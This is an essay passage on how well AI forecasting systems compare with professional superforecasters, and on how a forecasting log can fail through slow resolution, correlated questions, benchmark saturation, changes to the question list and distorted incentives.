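On short-range questions, forecasting programs are now about as accurate as professionals. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus' professionals beat the best team of programs by 20 points per question. The gap fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer, and Wilson's analysis found that chance could easily produce a gap that small. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals still took the top four places.

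The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from July 2026 on a different set of questions. The superforecasters in that comparison last made predictions in 2024, so the institute estimated statistically how they would do on newer questions. It planned to collect new forecasts from them in the autumn.

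Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the claim in *Not So Fast*. It objects that many of the questions can be answered from sports or climate records, and that some AI systems may copy market prices. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* supports the second objection. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 did worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably did better. An AI forecast recorded in a log should therefore come from a system that hasn't seen a market price or the human's answer. Otherwise, it may add nothing new.

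The results also cover only the near future. Metaculus' spring tournament, for example, had 297 scored questions that resolved between January and May. Researchers can't easily test today's systems on long-range questions from the past, because the systems may have learned the answers in training.

Planned updates depend on conditional forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions in about late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Researchers who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. One experiment uses a computer strategy game because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what would have happened.

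AI forecasters may be least reliable on AI itself, and their near-parity with professionals helps little if the professionals are wrong too. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In September, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one, which had a surprisal of 4.3 bits under that forecast.

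The AI forecast is still worth recording as a baseline, like the trend rule. If a person's forecasts can't beat either, their judgement probably adds little. The log should include the exact AI model and prompt. When a newer model replaces the old one, both should answer all the open questions once, because otherwise a change in the forecast could come from the new model rather than from new evidence. Averaging several runs would also help, since Metaculus' *FutureEval* found that most winning programs combine several forecasts and adjust them for past overconfidence or underconfidence.

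### Where the procedure can fail

Few questions resolve quickly, so it takes years to learn who is well calibrated. Someone who completes twenty entries a year would need four and a half years to complete the ninety or so needed to distinguish 70% accuracy from 60%. Those entries would also have to be independent. Ten benchmark questions with a correlation of 0.5 provide less information than two independent ones, so adding questions on revenue, adoption, robotics and regulation would help more than adding benchmarks.

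When AI systems score near the top of a test, a forecasting question based on it can be removed before it resolves, or every forecaster can end up predicting 98%. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that organisers continually refresh, and tests whose problems stay secret. Each entry should also record who funded the test and who has seen its problems and solutions. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score.

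People also tend to choose questions about dramatic possibilities, and to drop or redefine those that stop looking interesting. A forecaster can guard against this by fixing the list of questions for the whole year and scoring every one. The AI Futures Project's grading of *AI 2027* shows how changing the list can affect the result. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The August estimate of 70% to 90% left out the predictions for benchmarks in mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, where progress had fallen short. Some of the apparent acceleration could therefore come from the shorter list, although Lifland and colleagues disclosed the change and there are good reasons to drop old predictions when measuring the current pace.

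Incentives can distort forecasts even when the question is well chosen. A contest that rewards only the winner encourages extreme forecasts, because a cautious one rarely comes first. Company staff may have reason to give a low probability of reaching a dangerous threshold, since a high one could mean more work and delay, and a low one makes the eventual result look more impressive. Paying staff according to a score such as surprisal, and keeping their names private, would weaken these motives but not remove them. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasts can influence what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that manufacturers felt they had to meet.

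A planned update can be wrong because the model behind it is wrong. In the sample entry, more than four doublings would raise the probability of the faster trend to 86% even if neither trend were true, so that row calls for the tests for misspecification before any update. Planned updates can also be too large, as the conditional forecasts in the 2025 biorisk study seem to have been. Forecasters should therefore note in each plan what else they imagine would be true if the result occurred.

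Forecasters should also be free to depart from the plan, as long as they record the planned figure, the figure they chose and the reason. They can score both figures when the next result arrives. If their chosen figures keep scoring better, the forecasters know something the model leaves out and should try to add it. If the planned figures keep scoring better, the forecasters should follow the plan more closely.
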